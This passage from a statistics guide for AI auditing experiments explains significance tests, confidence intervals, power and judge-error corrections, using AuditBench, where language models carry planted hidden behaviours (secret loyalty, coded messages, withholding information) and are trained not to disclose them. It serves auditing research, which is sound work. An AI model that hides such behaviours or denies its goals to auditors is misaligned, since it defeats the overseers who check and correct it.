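| Integrated gradients, ablation | 8 of 15 | 0.50 | 2.6 to 1 for guessing |
| Gaussian noising, all categories | 29 of 50 | 0.16 | 1.8 to 1 for guessing |
| Gaussian noising, trucks only | 27 of 50 | 0.34 | 3.4 to 1 for guessing |
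| MELBO | 21 or 22 of 50 | 0.90 or 0.84 | 12 or 10 to 1 for guessing |
| FGSM, all categories | 41 of 50 | 0.000003 | 18,000 to 1 for a real effect |
| FGSM, trucks only | 50 of 50 | about 1 in a million billion | 44 trillion to 1 for a real effect |

These p-values and Bayes factors do not account for the number of methods tried. A later section corrects for this.

The usual objection to the Bayesian approach is that the result depends on which accuracies one assumes a working method could have. If they are limited to between 50% and 60%, the Bayes factor for 11 out of 15 drops to 1.9. The factor can be at most 5.5, and only if one assumes that integrated gradients has a true accuracy of exactly 11/15, which nobody could have known beforehand. MELBO's result depends more on the assumed accuracies. Most of the evidence for guessing comes from ruling out high accuracies, so against a true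 accuracy of exactly 55%, a score of 22 out of 50 favours guessing by only 2.3 to 1.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how much probability one gives in advance to an accuracy of exactly one half. If one treats all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 11 out of 15 makes an accuracy above one half 25 times as probable as one below it. The probability of an accuracy of one half or less is then 0.038, not far from the p-value. *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) describes this kind of agreement for one-sided tests. The evidence looks much weaker if one gives guessing a substantial probability of its own, and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) makes the same point about Bayesian tests in general. An effect of exactly zero is implausible in many fields, because almost everything influences everything else a little. But an auditing method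 that doesn't respond to the tampering has a true accuracy of exactly one half if the order of the pairs is random. Many proposed methods may well be like that, so the more cautious figure of 2.9 to 1 seems the better guide here.

Bayes factors also do not depend on how the experimenters decided when to stop, which helps when nobody recorded that decision. The p-value of 0.059 is correct if they planned 15 trials. If they had planned to stop at the method's fourth mistake, and that came on the fifteenth trial, the same 11 successes would have a p-value of 0.029, but the Bayes factor would still be 2.9.

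The p-value requires no assumption about how accurate working methods are, so researchers who disagree about that can still agree on a threshold and know how often a guesser will pass it. It is also harder to adjust after the fact than a Bayes factor, because a researcher could choose the Bayes factor's assumed range of accuracies once the score is known. For a fixed number of trials, the two approaches rank scores in the same order. *On the Equivalence between Bayesian and Classical Hypothesis Testing* (2013) shows that this holds for one-sided tests whatever accuracies one assumes, so the dispute is about which scores should pass. For 15 pairs, the lowest score that passes at 0.05 is 12, which has a Bayes factor of 8.9 to 1. Someone who thought beforehand that one method in ten works would put the probability that a method with this score works at only 50%.

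## Stating how good the method may be, and how many trials would show it

A method that gets 59 of 100 pairs right has a p-value of 0.044, and one that gets 5 of 5 right has a p-value of 0.031. Although the p-values are similar, the methods may differ greatly in accuracy. The true accuracy of the first is probably no higher than 68%, while the second could be nearly perfect or only slightly better than chance. To show this difference, researchers need to report a confidence interval beside the p-value. This is a range computed so that it would contain the true accuracy in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%.

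### The usual interval and where it fails

The most common interval uses the normal approximation, which treats the observed accuracy as if it came from a bell curve. If a method gets *k* of *n* trials right, its observed accuracy is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far the observed accuracy typically falls from the true one. The middle 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this interval for tests of language models. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller had large benchmarks in mind and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000 questions, far more than the number of trials in an audit experiment.

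Integrated gradients scored 11 out of 15 in round 1, which gives a standard error of 0.114 and an interval from 51% to 96%. Guessing does at least this well about 1 time in 17, yet the interval excludes 50%, as if the result had ruled out guessing. When a method that only guesses is run on 15 pairs, this interval excludes 50% whenever the method gets 11 or more right or 4 or fewer. That happens 12% of the time, when it should happen at most 5% of the time.

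The interval fails for the version of FGSM that targeted only trucks and got 50 out of 50. Here *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the method can never be wrong. But a method with a true accuracy of 95% gets 50 out of 50 about 8% of the time. The interval can also go above 100% when a score is just short of perfect. For 14 out of 15, the upper limit is 106%.

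### The Wilson interval

The normal approximation computes the standard error from the observed accuracy, which may be far from the true accuracy. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed computing a standard error for each possible true accuracy instead. His interval contains every possible accuracy that differs from the observed one by at most 1.96 times the standard error computed for it.

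The score of 50 out of 50 is an observed accuracy of 100%. If the true accuracy were 95%, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the margin would be 1.96 times that, or 6.0 points. The observed score is only 5 points away, so the interval includes 95%. If the true accuracy were 90%, the margin would be 8.3 points and the observed score would be 10 points away, so the interval excludes 90%.

Solving for the two accuracies at the edge gives a formula that is easy to use by hand. For a 95% interval,

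centre = (*k* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84).

The constant 3.84 is 1.96², and 1.92 and 0.96 are half and a quarter of that. The centre of the interval is the accuracy we would get if we added about two right and two wrong verdicts to the results, which moves the interval away from 0% and 100%.

For 11 out of 15, the centre is 12.92 / 18.84 = 0.686. The value under the square root is 11 × 4 / 15 + 0.96 = 3.89, so the half-width is 1.96 × 1.97 / 18.84 = 0.205. The interval runs from 48% to 89%, so 15 pairs can't show whether integrated gradients is useless or very good. FGSM scored 41 out of 50 with all categories as targets, which gives an interval of 69% to 90%. For 50 out of 50, the lower limit is 93%.

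The intervals also differ among the methods that did not pass the test. The crosscoder got 9 of 15 right, which gives an interval of 36% to 80%, so it may still be a good method. MELBO's interval is 29% to 56% if it got 21 of 50 right, and 31% to 58% if it got 22. It may beat a coin slightly, but the data are hard to reconcile with a true accuracy of 70%. Gaussian noising gave 29 correct verdicts, so its interval is 44% to 71% if it was tested on 50 pairs.

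More trials narrow an interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If integrated gradients had scored at the same rate on four times as many pairs, with 44 out of 60, the interval would be 61% to 83%, about half as wide.

### Two alternatives

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial formula. It excludes any accuracy at which the probability of scoring at least as high as the observed score, or at least as low, is below 2.5%. For 11 out of 15, the interval runs from 44.9%, where the probability of 11 or more correct is 2.5%, to 92.2%, where the probability of 11 or fewer is 2.5%. In a spreadsheet, =BETA.INV(0.025, 11, 5) gives the lower limit and =BETA.INV(0.975, 12, 4) gives the upper one.

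The Bayesian beta interval is the middle 95% of the probability distribution for the true accuracy, given the data and a starting assumption that all accuracies from 0% to 100% are equally likely. For 11 out of 15, the spreadsheet formulas for its lower and upper limits are =BETA.INV(0.025, 12, 5) and =BETA.INV(0.975, 12, 5). Anyone who accepts the starting assumption can say that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this range, which a confidence interval does not justify. But the assumption gives no special weight to an accuracy of exactly one half, so the interval cannot replace the Bayes factor as a test of guessing.

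| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 15 | 51% to 96% | 48% to 89% | 45% to 92% | 48% to 89% |
| 41 of 50 | 71% to 93% | 69% to 90% | 69% to 91% | 69% to 90% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

A 95% interval can seem to contradict a one-sided test. A score of 59 out of 100 passes the one-sided test at 0.05, but its 95% Wilson interval, 49% to 68%, includes 50%. This happens because a 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so it matches a two-sided test at 0.05. The 90% interval, 51% to 67%, matches the one-sided test. Researchers can report either, as long as they say which.

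### What simulations show

In a simulation, researchers choose the true accuracy, so they can measure how often an interval contains it. This share is the interval's coverage, and it should be close to 95% for a 95% interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT [central limit theorem] in LLM Evals*, argued against applying Miller's advice to small samples. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They repeated the whole procedure five times. Intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy too rarely at every size. Even with 100 trials, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

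The bootstrap, a popular alternative, also did badly. It resamples the observed verdicts at random, with replacement, and measures how much the accuracy varies between the new samples. If all 50 verdicts are correct, every new sample is also 50 out of 50, so this interval has zero width too. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but they consider it wider than necessary.

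The main simulation favours the Bayesian interval somewhat, because it draws the true accuracies from the same even spread that the interval assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tried accuracies clustered around particular values. In those tests the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of trials grew.

The problems with the normal approximation also occur in real results. Bowyer and colleagues used it to compute intervals for language models' scores on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. In both, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

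*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested more intervals on samples of 15 to 100. It simulated 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 sets of results for each combination of pass rate and sample size. With 15 trials, the Wilson interval averaged 95.6% coverage, compared with 69.1% for the normal approximation, 69.4% for the bootstrap and 98.6% for Clopper-Pearson. With 100 trials, the normal approximation and the bootstrap still averaged only about 91%.

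The 69% reflects the many extreme pass rates in this simulation. A method with a true accuracy of 98% gets 15 out of 15 about 74% of the time, and the normal interval then has zero width and excludes the true accuracy. When the true accuracy is 70%, the same interval contains it 95% of the time with 15 trials, as it should. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the normal approximation had 85% coverage with 15 items and the Wilson interval had 96%. Auditors don't know beforehand whether the normal approximation will work well for their method's accuracy, and the Wilson interval takes no more work, so they have little reason to use the normal approximation.

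Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for single pass rates and strongly advises against the bootstrap for samples below 100. A Bayesian interval did about as well, and Arawjo preferred Wilson partly to stay with one school of statistics. Cautious researchers have one reason to use Clopper-Pearson, which is that its coverage never fell below 95% for any combination of pass rate and sample size, while Wilson's fell to 90.8% in the worst case. But Clopper-Pearson's intervals were about 10% wider on average.

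Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff is a judgement based loosely on the simulations and on research into correcting LLM judges' marks. The exact binomial test is valid for any number of trials, though intervals for very small samples are wide. Anthropic's automated auditor scored 7 out of 10, which gives a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%. Publishing that interval seems more useful than publishing only the count, which readers will probably take to mean about 70%.

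All these intervals assume that the trials are independent. Chandrahas (2026) presents *evalci*, a software library that computes Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, and warns against using either for correlated scores. A later section covers intervals for correlated trials.

### When the trials are not a random sample

An interval allows for luck in which trials the experimenters drew, but not for a difference between those trials and the ones readers care about. For example, *WORDPOLO* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) tests four language models on a word game in which players search for a secret word and learn after each guess how close it was in meaning. The models were tested on 50 puzzles and on the full set of 1,500.

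| Model | Solved, 50 puzzles | 95% Wilson interval | Solved, 1,500 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 29% to 56% | 35% |
| Qwen 3, reasoning off | 36% | 24% to 50% | 18% |
| Llama 4 | 16% | 8% to 29% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 2% to 16% | 4% |

For three of the models, the solve rate on the full set falls within the interval from the 50 puzzles, but Qwen 3's rate falls well outside it. A model that solves 18% of puzzles would solve at least 18 out of 50 in only about one in 500 random samples, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. But McDonald and Emami picked the 50 puzzles by hand rather than at random, ten from each of five categories such as people and locations, and these may have suited Qwen 3 better than the rest.

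The 93% lower limit for FGSM applies only to further pairs made in the same way, with the same red triangle and the same target category. If the red team had used a different trigger, FGSM's true accuracy could be far below 93%, and no interval computed from these 50 pairs would show that.

### How often a working method passes

With 15 pairs, a method must get at least 12 right to reach significance. A method with a true accuracy of 70% will average 10.5, so it usually falls short. It reaches significance only 29.7% of the time, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities of scoring 12 (17.0%), 13 (9.2%), 14 (3.1%) and 15 (0.5%).

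This is the test's power, the probability that it will detect a method that beats chance by a stated amount. A method with a true accuracy of 70% fails this test 70% of the time, and a guessing method fails it 98% of the time. Failure is only 1.4 times as likely for a guessing method, so failing is very weak evidence that a method is useless.

The table gives the power of the exact one-sided test when the auditing method must pick the tampered model from each pair. It also gives the fewest pairs needed for at least 80% power, a common target.

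| True accuracy | Power, 15 pairs (12 needed) | Power, 30 pairs (20 needed) | Power, 50 pairs (32 needed) | Fewest pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 34% | 158 (90 needed) |
| 70% | 30% | 73% | 86% | 37 (24 needed) |
| 80% | 65% | 97% | over 99% | 18 (13 needed) |
| 90% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | 8 (7 needed) |

A few dozen pairs are enough to detect a method that is right 70% or 80% of the time, but not one that is right 60% of the time. *AuditBench* has 56 tampered models, so researchers could already assemble 37 pairs, although many would share a planted behaviour. Assembling 158 pairs would take far more models. Even if the round 1 test of Gaussian noising used 50 pairs, it had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60%.

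A bell-curve formula gives a quick estimate of the number of pairs needed for 80% power. For a true accuracy of *t*,

*n* ≈ ((0.822 + 0.842 × √(*t*(1 − *t*))) / (*t* − 0.5))².

The formula gives 37 pairs for a true accuracy of 70% and 153 for 60%. The second figure is slightly too low, because the exact test doesn't quite reach 80% power with 153 pairs. Small advantages take many more pairs to detect, because halving the gap between the true accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number needed. A true accuracy of 55% takes more than 600.

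Adding a pair can reduce the power. With 37 pairs, the threshold is 24 and a method with 70% accuracy passes 81% of the time. With 38 pairs, the threshold rises to 25 and the power drops to 77%, and with 39 pairs the power is 74%. The threshold must be a whole number of correct verdicts, so the test is stricter at some sample sizes than at others. Researchers planning to use roughly 40 pairs should calculate the exact power for several nearby numbers before choosing one.

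Published power formulas for language-model tests are often meant for comparing two models. Miller gives one for two models answering the same questions, and in a worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions. The power function in *evalci* also compares two models. Both would give the wrong number of trials for testing a method against a fixed chance level of one half, because only the method's accuracy is uncertain in that test. An audit experiment also rarely needs to detect a difference as small as three points.

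Researchers should plan for the lowest accuracy at which the method would be useful. If auditors would only use a method that is right at least 80% of the time, 18 pairs are enough for a first test, and missing a method with 60% accuracy does little harm. If they would combine several weak methods, 60% accuracy may be worth detecting, but a method that accurate would pass a 15-pair test only 9% of the time, so a test that small would be nearly pointless.

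### Why small studies that pass overstate accuracy

Low power also inflates the scores that pass. With 15 pairs, a method needs at least 12 correct (80%) to pass, so one with a true accuracy of 70% can pass only by luck. Its passing runs average 12.56 correct, or 84%, so a reader who sees only those runs would overestimate its accuracy by about 14 points.

The table shows this for other accuracies. Its last column gives the share of passing runs in which the 95% Wilson interval contains the true accuracy.

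| True accuracy | Runs that reach 12 of 15 | Average score of those runs | Intervals that contain the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 82% | 0% |
| 60% | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | 84% | 88% |
| 80% | 65% | 86% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% | 100% |

The average passing score is nearly the same for a guesser as for a method that is right 70% of the time, so a passing score in a study of this size is little help in estimating the method's accuracy. The 95% confidence interval is also less reliable after a pass, because the 95% applies to all runs, not just those that pass. For a guesser, the interval after a pass never contains the true accuracy of 50%, because every passing score is too far above it.

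Larger experiments largely avoid this problem. With 37 pairs, a method with 70% accuracy passes four times out of five, and its passing scores average 73%. FGSM's 41 out of 50 is far above the 32 it needed, and a method with a true accuracy anywhere near 82% would almost always pass with 50 pairs, so the requirement to pass hardly inflates the score. (Choosing the best of several methods can inflate it in another way, which a later section covers.)

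The simplest protection is for researchers to publish every result, including those that did not pass, because the distortion comes from seeing only the successes. They should also be careful when using a small study to plan a larger one. Suppose a method passes with 12 out of 15, and the researchers take that 80% at face value and plan a second experiment with 18 pairs. If the true accuracy is 70%, the second experiment has only a 53% chance of passing, and a failure could easily lead them to abandon a method that works.

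## Testing against a baseline that was itself measured

The tests described so far compare a score with a chance level set by the rules of the experiment, such as one half for picking the tampered model from a pair. The rules don't set a chance level when an auditor has to describe the hidden behaviour in its own words. Experimenters then have to measure how well a less informed auditor does, and that measurement is uncertain too.

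### Why free-text answers have no fixed chance level

A blind description sometimes matches the planted behaviour by luck, and this is more likely when the auditor may submit more descriptions. If each guess has a 3% chance of matching, ten guesses at different behaviours have up to a 30% chance of including a match.

It also depends on how common the behaviour is. Many language models flatter their users, so an auditor who knew nothing about a model might well guess that it does. Hardly anyone would guess that a model hides coded messages about AI welfare in text it believes will become training data. *AuditBench* includes both behaviours. An auditor who had read its list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without contacting the model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* ruled this out by using an auditor whose knowledge stops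 before *AuditBench* appeared.

The judge's leniency also matters. In the same work, the researchers trained copies of *AuditBench* models on the originals' answers to see if this made them more open about the hidden behaviour. An LLM judge marked an auditor's description as partly right if it had the topic, and as exact if it also had how the behaviour shows itself. When the auditor read 20 answers from a model and partial matches counted, it succeeded on 87% of attempts with the copies and 80% with the originals. When it read 50 answers and only exact matches counted, it did better on the originals, succeeding on 62% of attempts compared with 49% for the copies. For one of the copies, the auditor typically wrote that the model advocates animal welfare, but missed that it withholds information from users who might harm animals.

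### How *AuditBench* compares auditing tools

The 56 models in *AuditBench* are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it. The auditor is an agent built on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the model has a planted behaviour and asked to identify it. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the agent narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. An LLM judge then compares the guesses with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if at least one guess matches. The judge is instructed to reject vague or general descriptions.

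The default agent can only chat with the model, by setting standing instructions, sending messages and continuing conversations. In the other 12 configurations, it can also use one auditing tool. Each configuration ran 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all.

| Configuration | Success rate | Difference from default, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
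| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| Default agent, chat only | 35.5% | – |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

In text completion, the model continues raw text, such as the opening of a memo, instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it begin its answer with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent reads the results. Without the second model, the three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, about the same as the default agent.

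Honesty steering changes a model's internal activity by adding a pattern computed from honest and dishonest answers. Steered models often report faults they don't have, and the agent then wastes time on false leads. The agent succeeds 22.3% of the time with this tool and considerably more often without it. On its own, 22.3% might look respectable, since the agent had to name a behaviour with no list to choose from.

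### Three baselines and what each isolates

The simplest baseline, which Sheshadri and colleagues used, is the same agent without the tool. Both versions have the same number of guesses, the same models to audit and the same judge, so the difference between their scores shows what the tool adds.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a measured baseline even though their task had right and wrong answers. An agent read a conversation and judged whether a stated change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The researchers compared an agent that also had a tool with one that had only the conversation, because an agent might beat a coin toss just by reading the conversation. None of the three tools they tested improved on that baseline. The tools changed some of the agent's answers for the better but misled it in other cases.

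A no-tool baseline can't show how much of the default agent's 35.5% comes from detection, because some of it may come from guesses the agent would make about any language model. To measure this, experimenters can run the agent on clean models and mark each list of guesses against every planted behaviour in turn. If these lists matched 5% of the time, most of the 35.5% would reflect something the agent had found in the tampered models, but very little of it would if they matched 30% of the time.

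*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* includes a test of this kind, although it scored a model's own statements rather than an auditor's guesses. The researchers made a copy of a clean model, pressed it to name its goals, and had a judge compare its answers with all 14 behaviours. For 12 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the answers matched at any of the 35 training stages they checked. For the other two, seeking an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, the highest rate was 16.5%. Copies of the models that had these two behaviours reached 100% and 97%, so the evidence for them was still strong. But a rate of 15% would be weak evidence for either of them and much stronger evidence for any of the other 12.

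Testing on clean models also measures how often an auditor raises a false alarm. The same researchers gave an auditor 50 answers from an untampered Llama model. The auditor correctly concluded that there was nothing to find 53% of the time when the model had the ordinary prompt, but only 8% of the time when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal. *AuditBench*'s agent would probably raise a false alarm nearly every time, since it is told that there is definitely a planted behaviour.

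The third baseline needs no new audits. Experimenters take the guesses from a run on one model and have the judge mark them against a behaviour planted in a different model. For example, the judge might mark the ten guesses about the animal-welfare model against a secret loyalty to Russia. A match must then come from a lucky guess or a lenient judge. *AuditBench* has 13 other behaviours to mark each list against, so the 896 runs of one configuration would supply 11,648 comparisons. This baseline is slightly too high because some behaviours overlap. A correct guess that one model flatters its users might also be marked correct for the model that agrees with users when they are wrong.

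Marking guesses against the wrong behaviour also accounts for side effects of training, which a comparison with a clean model can't do. Training a behaviour into a model can cause other oddities, and an agent may notice these and base its guess on them. In an early version of *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tampered models went on to write the user's reply after their own answer, because of a fault in the training data. Other tampered models would share many such oddities, which a clean model would lack.

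| Baseline | What the difference from it shows | Used for *AuditBench*'s success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent without the tool | What the tool adds | Yes |
| Same agent on a clean model | What planting the behaviour adds to the number of matches | No |
| Guesses marked against another model's behaviour | How far the guesses fit this model's behaviour in particular | No |

Unlike a chance level, a measured baseline can change when researchers repeat the experiment. The March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues reports about 37% for the default agent. The 35.5% comes from a version of the paper produced after they corrected the faulty data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments.

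### Comparing two measured rates

Four models in *AuditBench* express scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific laws come up. On one of them, the default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features, the agent found it in 8 of 16.

The test has to allow for luck in both scores, because the default agent's 1 in 16 is only an estimate of its true success rate. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 1% to 28%, and an agent with a true rate of 28% would succeed at least 8 times in 16 trials about 5% of the time. An exact binomial test that treats 1 in 16 as the chance level ignores this uncertainty and gives a probability of only about two in a million for the same result.

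Fisher's exact test does this with the same counting that Ronald Fisher used for the cups of tea.

| | Found the behaviour | Missed it | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with sparse autoencoder | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Default agent | 1 | 15 | 16 |

If the tool makes no difference, the 9 successes were equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 32 runs, which can be chosen in 28,048,800 ways. The observed result, with 8 successes among the 16 runs with the tool and 1 among the 16 without it, can happen in 12,870 × 16 = 205,920 ways. The only result more favourable to the tool, with all 9 successes among the runs that used it, can happen in 11,440 ways. The probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one is therefore 217,360 / 28,048,800 = 0.0077. In a spreadsheet, =1-HYPGEOM.DIST(7, 16, 9, 32, TRUE) gives the same figure.

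A two-sided test is better here because a tool can also make an agent worse, as honesty steering did. With equal numbers of runs on each side, the two-sided test doubles the p-value to 0.015. That is still significant at the 0.05 level, but it is much weaker evidence than a p-value of two in a million.

A tool also needs more successes to beat a measured baseline than a known chance level. If chance is known to be 1 in 16, 4 successes out of 16 pass a one-sided test at 0.05. If the baseline is a default agent that succeeded once in 16 runs, the tool needs 6. More baseline runs would help, and they are especially worthwhile when many tools share one baseline. If the default agent had succeeded in 4 runs out of 64, the same rate, the one-sided p-value for 8 out of 16 would have been 0.00014 instead of 0.0077.

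The sparse autoencoder result also calls for caution because Sheshadri and colleagues presented it as a case study, chosen from 672 combinations of 12 tools and 56 models. Even if no tool had any effect, chance could be expected to produce up to five improvements with a one-sided p-value this small. A later section explains how to correct for this kind of selection. The records of the runs offer some support for the result, because the tool showed the agent features about AI governance and regulation, and the agent then questioned the model on those subjects.

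Three other tools did better still on this model. The agent succeeded 14 times out of 16 with activation oracles, which describe internal activity in words, and 15 times each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. Those results have two-sided p-values below 0.00001, so even one of them would be unlikely to occur by chance among 672 combinations. But they are not independent, because all four tools are compared with the same 16 runs of the default agent. If the default agent was unlucky in those runs, every tool looks better than it should.

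Fisher's test on 16 runs per side supports a conclusion about this one model. Applying it to the overall rates, as if each configuration had 896 independent runs, would exaggerate the evidence, as the next section explains.

### Two methods tested on the same models

Fisher's test treats the two sets of trials as independent, but often both methods audit the same models, and some models are easy for any method while others are hard. Comparing the methods model by model removes this variation in difficulty.

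Suppose two methods each give one verdict on the same 30 models.

| | Method B right | Method B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method A right | 9 | 9 |
| Method A wrong | 1 | 11 |

Of 30 models, method A is right on 18 and method B on 10. On 20 of the models, both methods are right or both are wrong, so these results give no reason to prefer either. On the other 10, only one method is right, and A is right on 9 of them. If the methods were equally good, each of these 10 models would be equally likely to favour A or B, and the probability of at least 9 favouring A would be 11/1,024 = 0.011, or 0.021 two-sided (exact binomial test).

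This is McNemar's test. Fisher's test on the same totals, 18 out of 30 against 10 out of 30, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.069, because it ignores that both methods were tested on the same models. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a general one, uses McNemar's test for this reason. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, using 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same questions. The paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction is largest when the two methods tend to succeed and fail on the same items.

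With few trials, the binomial formula is the best way to compute the p-value. Chandrahas's software library uses it whenever the methods disagree on fewer than 25 items. For small samples, Arawjo recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This makes the test less strict and would lower the p-value in the example from 0.021 to 0.012.

McNemar's test requires each method's verdict on each model, but many papers publish only totals. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) sets a good example by counting "fixes", where the new method is right and the old one wrong, and "breaks", where the reverse is true. Balappanawar and colleagues published no pair-by-pair verdicts, but their round 1 totals are enough to decide two comparisons if the variants of each method ran on the same pairs.

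Integrated gradients got 11 out of 15 right and its ablation variant got 8, so integrated gradients must have won exactly three more of the pairs on which they disagreed. The strongest evidence this allows is three wins to none, which has a two-sided p-value of 0.25. Any other split, such as four to one, is weaker evidence. The data therefore can't show that either variant is better, even though only integrated gradients looked like a success.

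FGSM got 41 out of 50 right with all categories as targets and 50 out of 50 with trucks alone. The trucks-only variant was therefore right on all nine pairs where the two variants disagreed. The two-sided p-value is 2/512 = 0.004, which is good evidence that restricting the target to trucks improved the method.

### When the judge makes mistakes

All these tests take each verdict's mark as correct. An LLM judge sometimes accepts a wrong description or rejects a right one, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this distorts a success rate. If a judge accepts a share *u* of the right answers and a share *v* of the wrong ones, then a method with a true success rate of *t* will on average receive a score of

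*u* × *t* + *v* × (1 − *t*).

One of their examples is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With this judge, a method that never succeeds scores 30%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 42%. The judge flatters every method with a true success rate below 75% and understates the rest. Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the true rate from the observed score *s*:

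*t* = (*s* − *v*) / (*u* − *v*).

If the judge errs equally often for two methods, its errors shrink the observed difference between them but don't create one where there is none. The danger is a judge biased towards one method, because that bias can produce a false difference. For example, LLM judges tend to give higher scores to longer and more confident answers, and one auditing tool may lead an agent to write longer reports than another.

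Suppose two tools both have a true success rate of 40%, and the judge accepts every right description. It also accepts 5% of the first tool's wrong descriptions and 20% of the second's. The first tool will then score 43% on average and the second 52%. With 896 independent runs for each, a gap of that size has a p-value of about 0.0001, although the tools are equally good. More runs would lower the p-value further.

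Checking the judge's overall agreement with people would not reveal the problem. In this example, the judge agrees with a perfect human marker 92.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, would be 0.85, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

Arawjo found the same thing in simulated experiments with no true difference. When a test at the 0.05 level used a biased judge's raw marks, it found a difference in far more than 5% of these experiments. In one case with right-or-wrong marks, the false positive rate was about 37% even though agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81. Higher agreement lowered the risk for right-or-wrong marks but did not remove it. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

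Arawjo also gives an example with real data, using 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average scores agreed reasonably well with those of trained human markers (weighted kappa of 0.66). The models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another.

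A technique called prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's error, which it estimates by having people mark a random sample of the answers. The simplest version subtracts the estimated error from the judge's success rate. Suppose the judge accepts 60 of a method's 100 reports, and people mark 30 of the 100, drawn at random. The judge accepted 18 of those 30, but the people accept only 13. The judge's rate is therefore too high by an estimated 5/30, or about 17 points, and the corrected success rate is 60% − 17% = 43%. With only 30 reports checked, the correction is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the confidence interval and p-value must allow for that. When Arawjo corrected the essay scores this way, using 30 human-marked essays per topic, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 repetitions with different random samples of essays,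 the corrected test found a false difference 5% of the time, as it should.

The sample must be random, because people who choose which reports to check may pick the easy ones. It must also cover each method separately, to show whether the judge favours one of them. It must exclude any reports used to improve the judge's instructions, since they would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per method and sets 15 as the minimum. For *AuditBench*, 30 marks for each of the 13 configurations would mean checking 390 lists of guesses, about 3% of the total.

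Lee and colleagues use human marks differently. They use them to estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then put both rates into the formula above. The marked answers can come from a separate collection with a different mix of right and wrong answers, as long as the judge accepts each kind at the same rate in both collections. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, they calculate that an interval less than 10 percentage points wide can require about 200 marked answers, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other answers.

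An experiment with a few dozen trials seldom needs either correction, because people can mark 30 or 40 descriptions by hand in an afternoon. They can use a definition of a match written beforehand and mark without knowing which method produced each description.

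## Counting independent trials when runs or models are related

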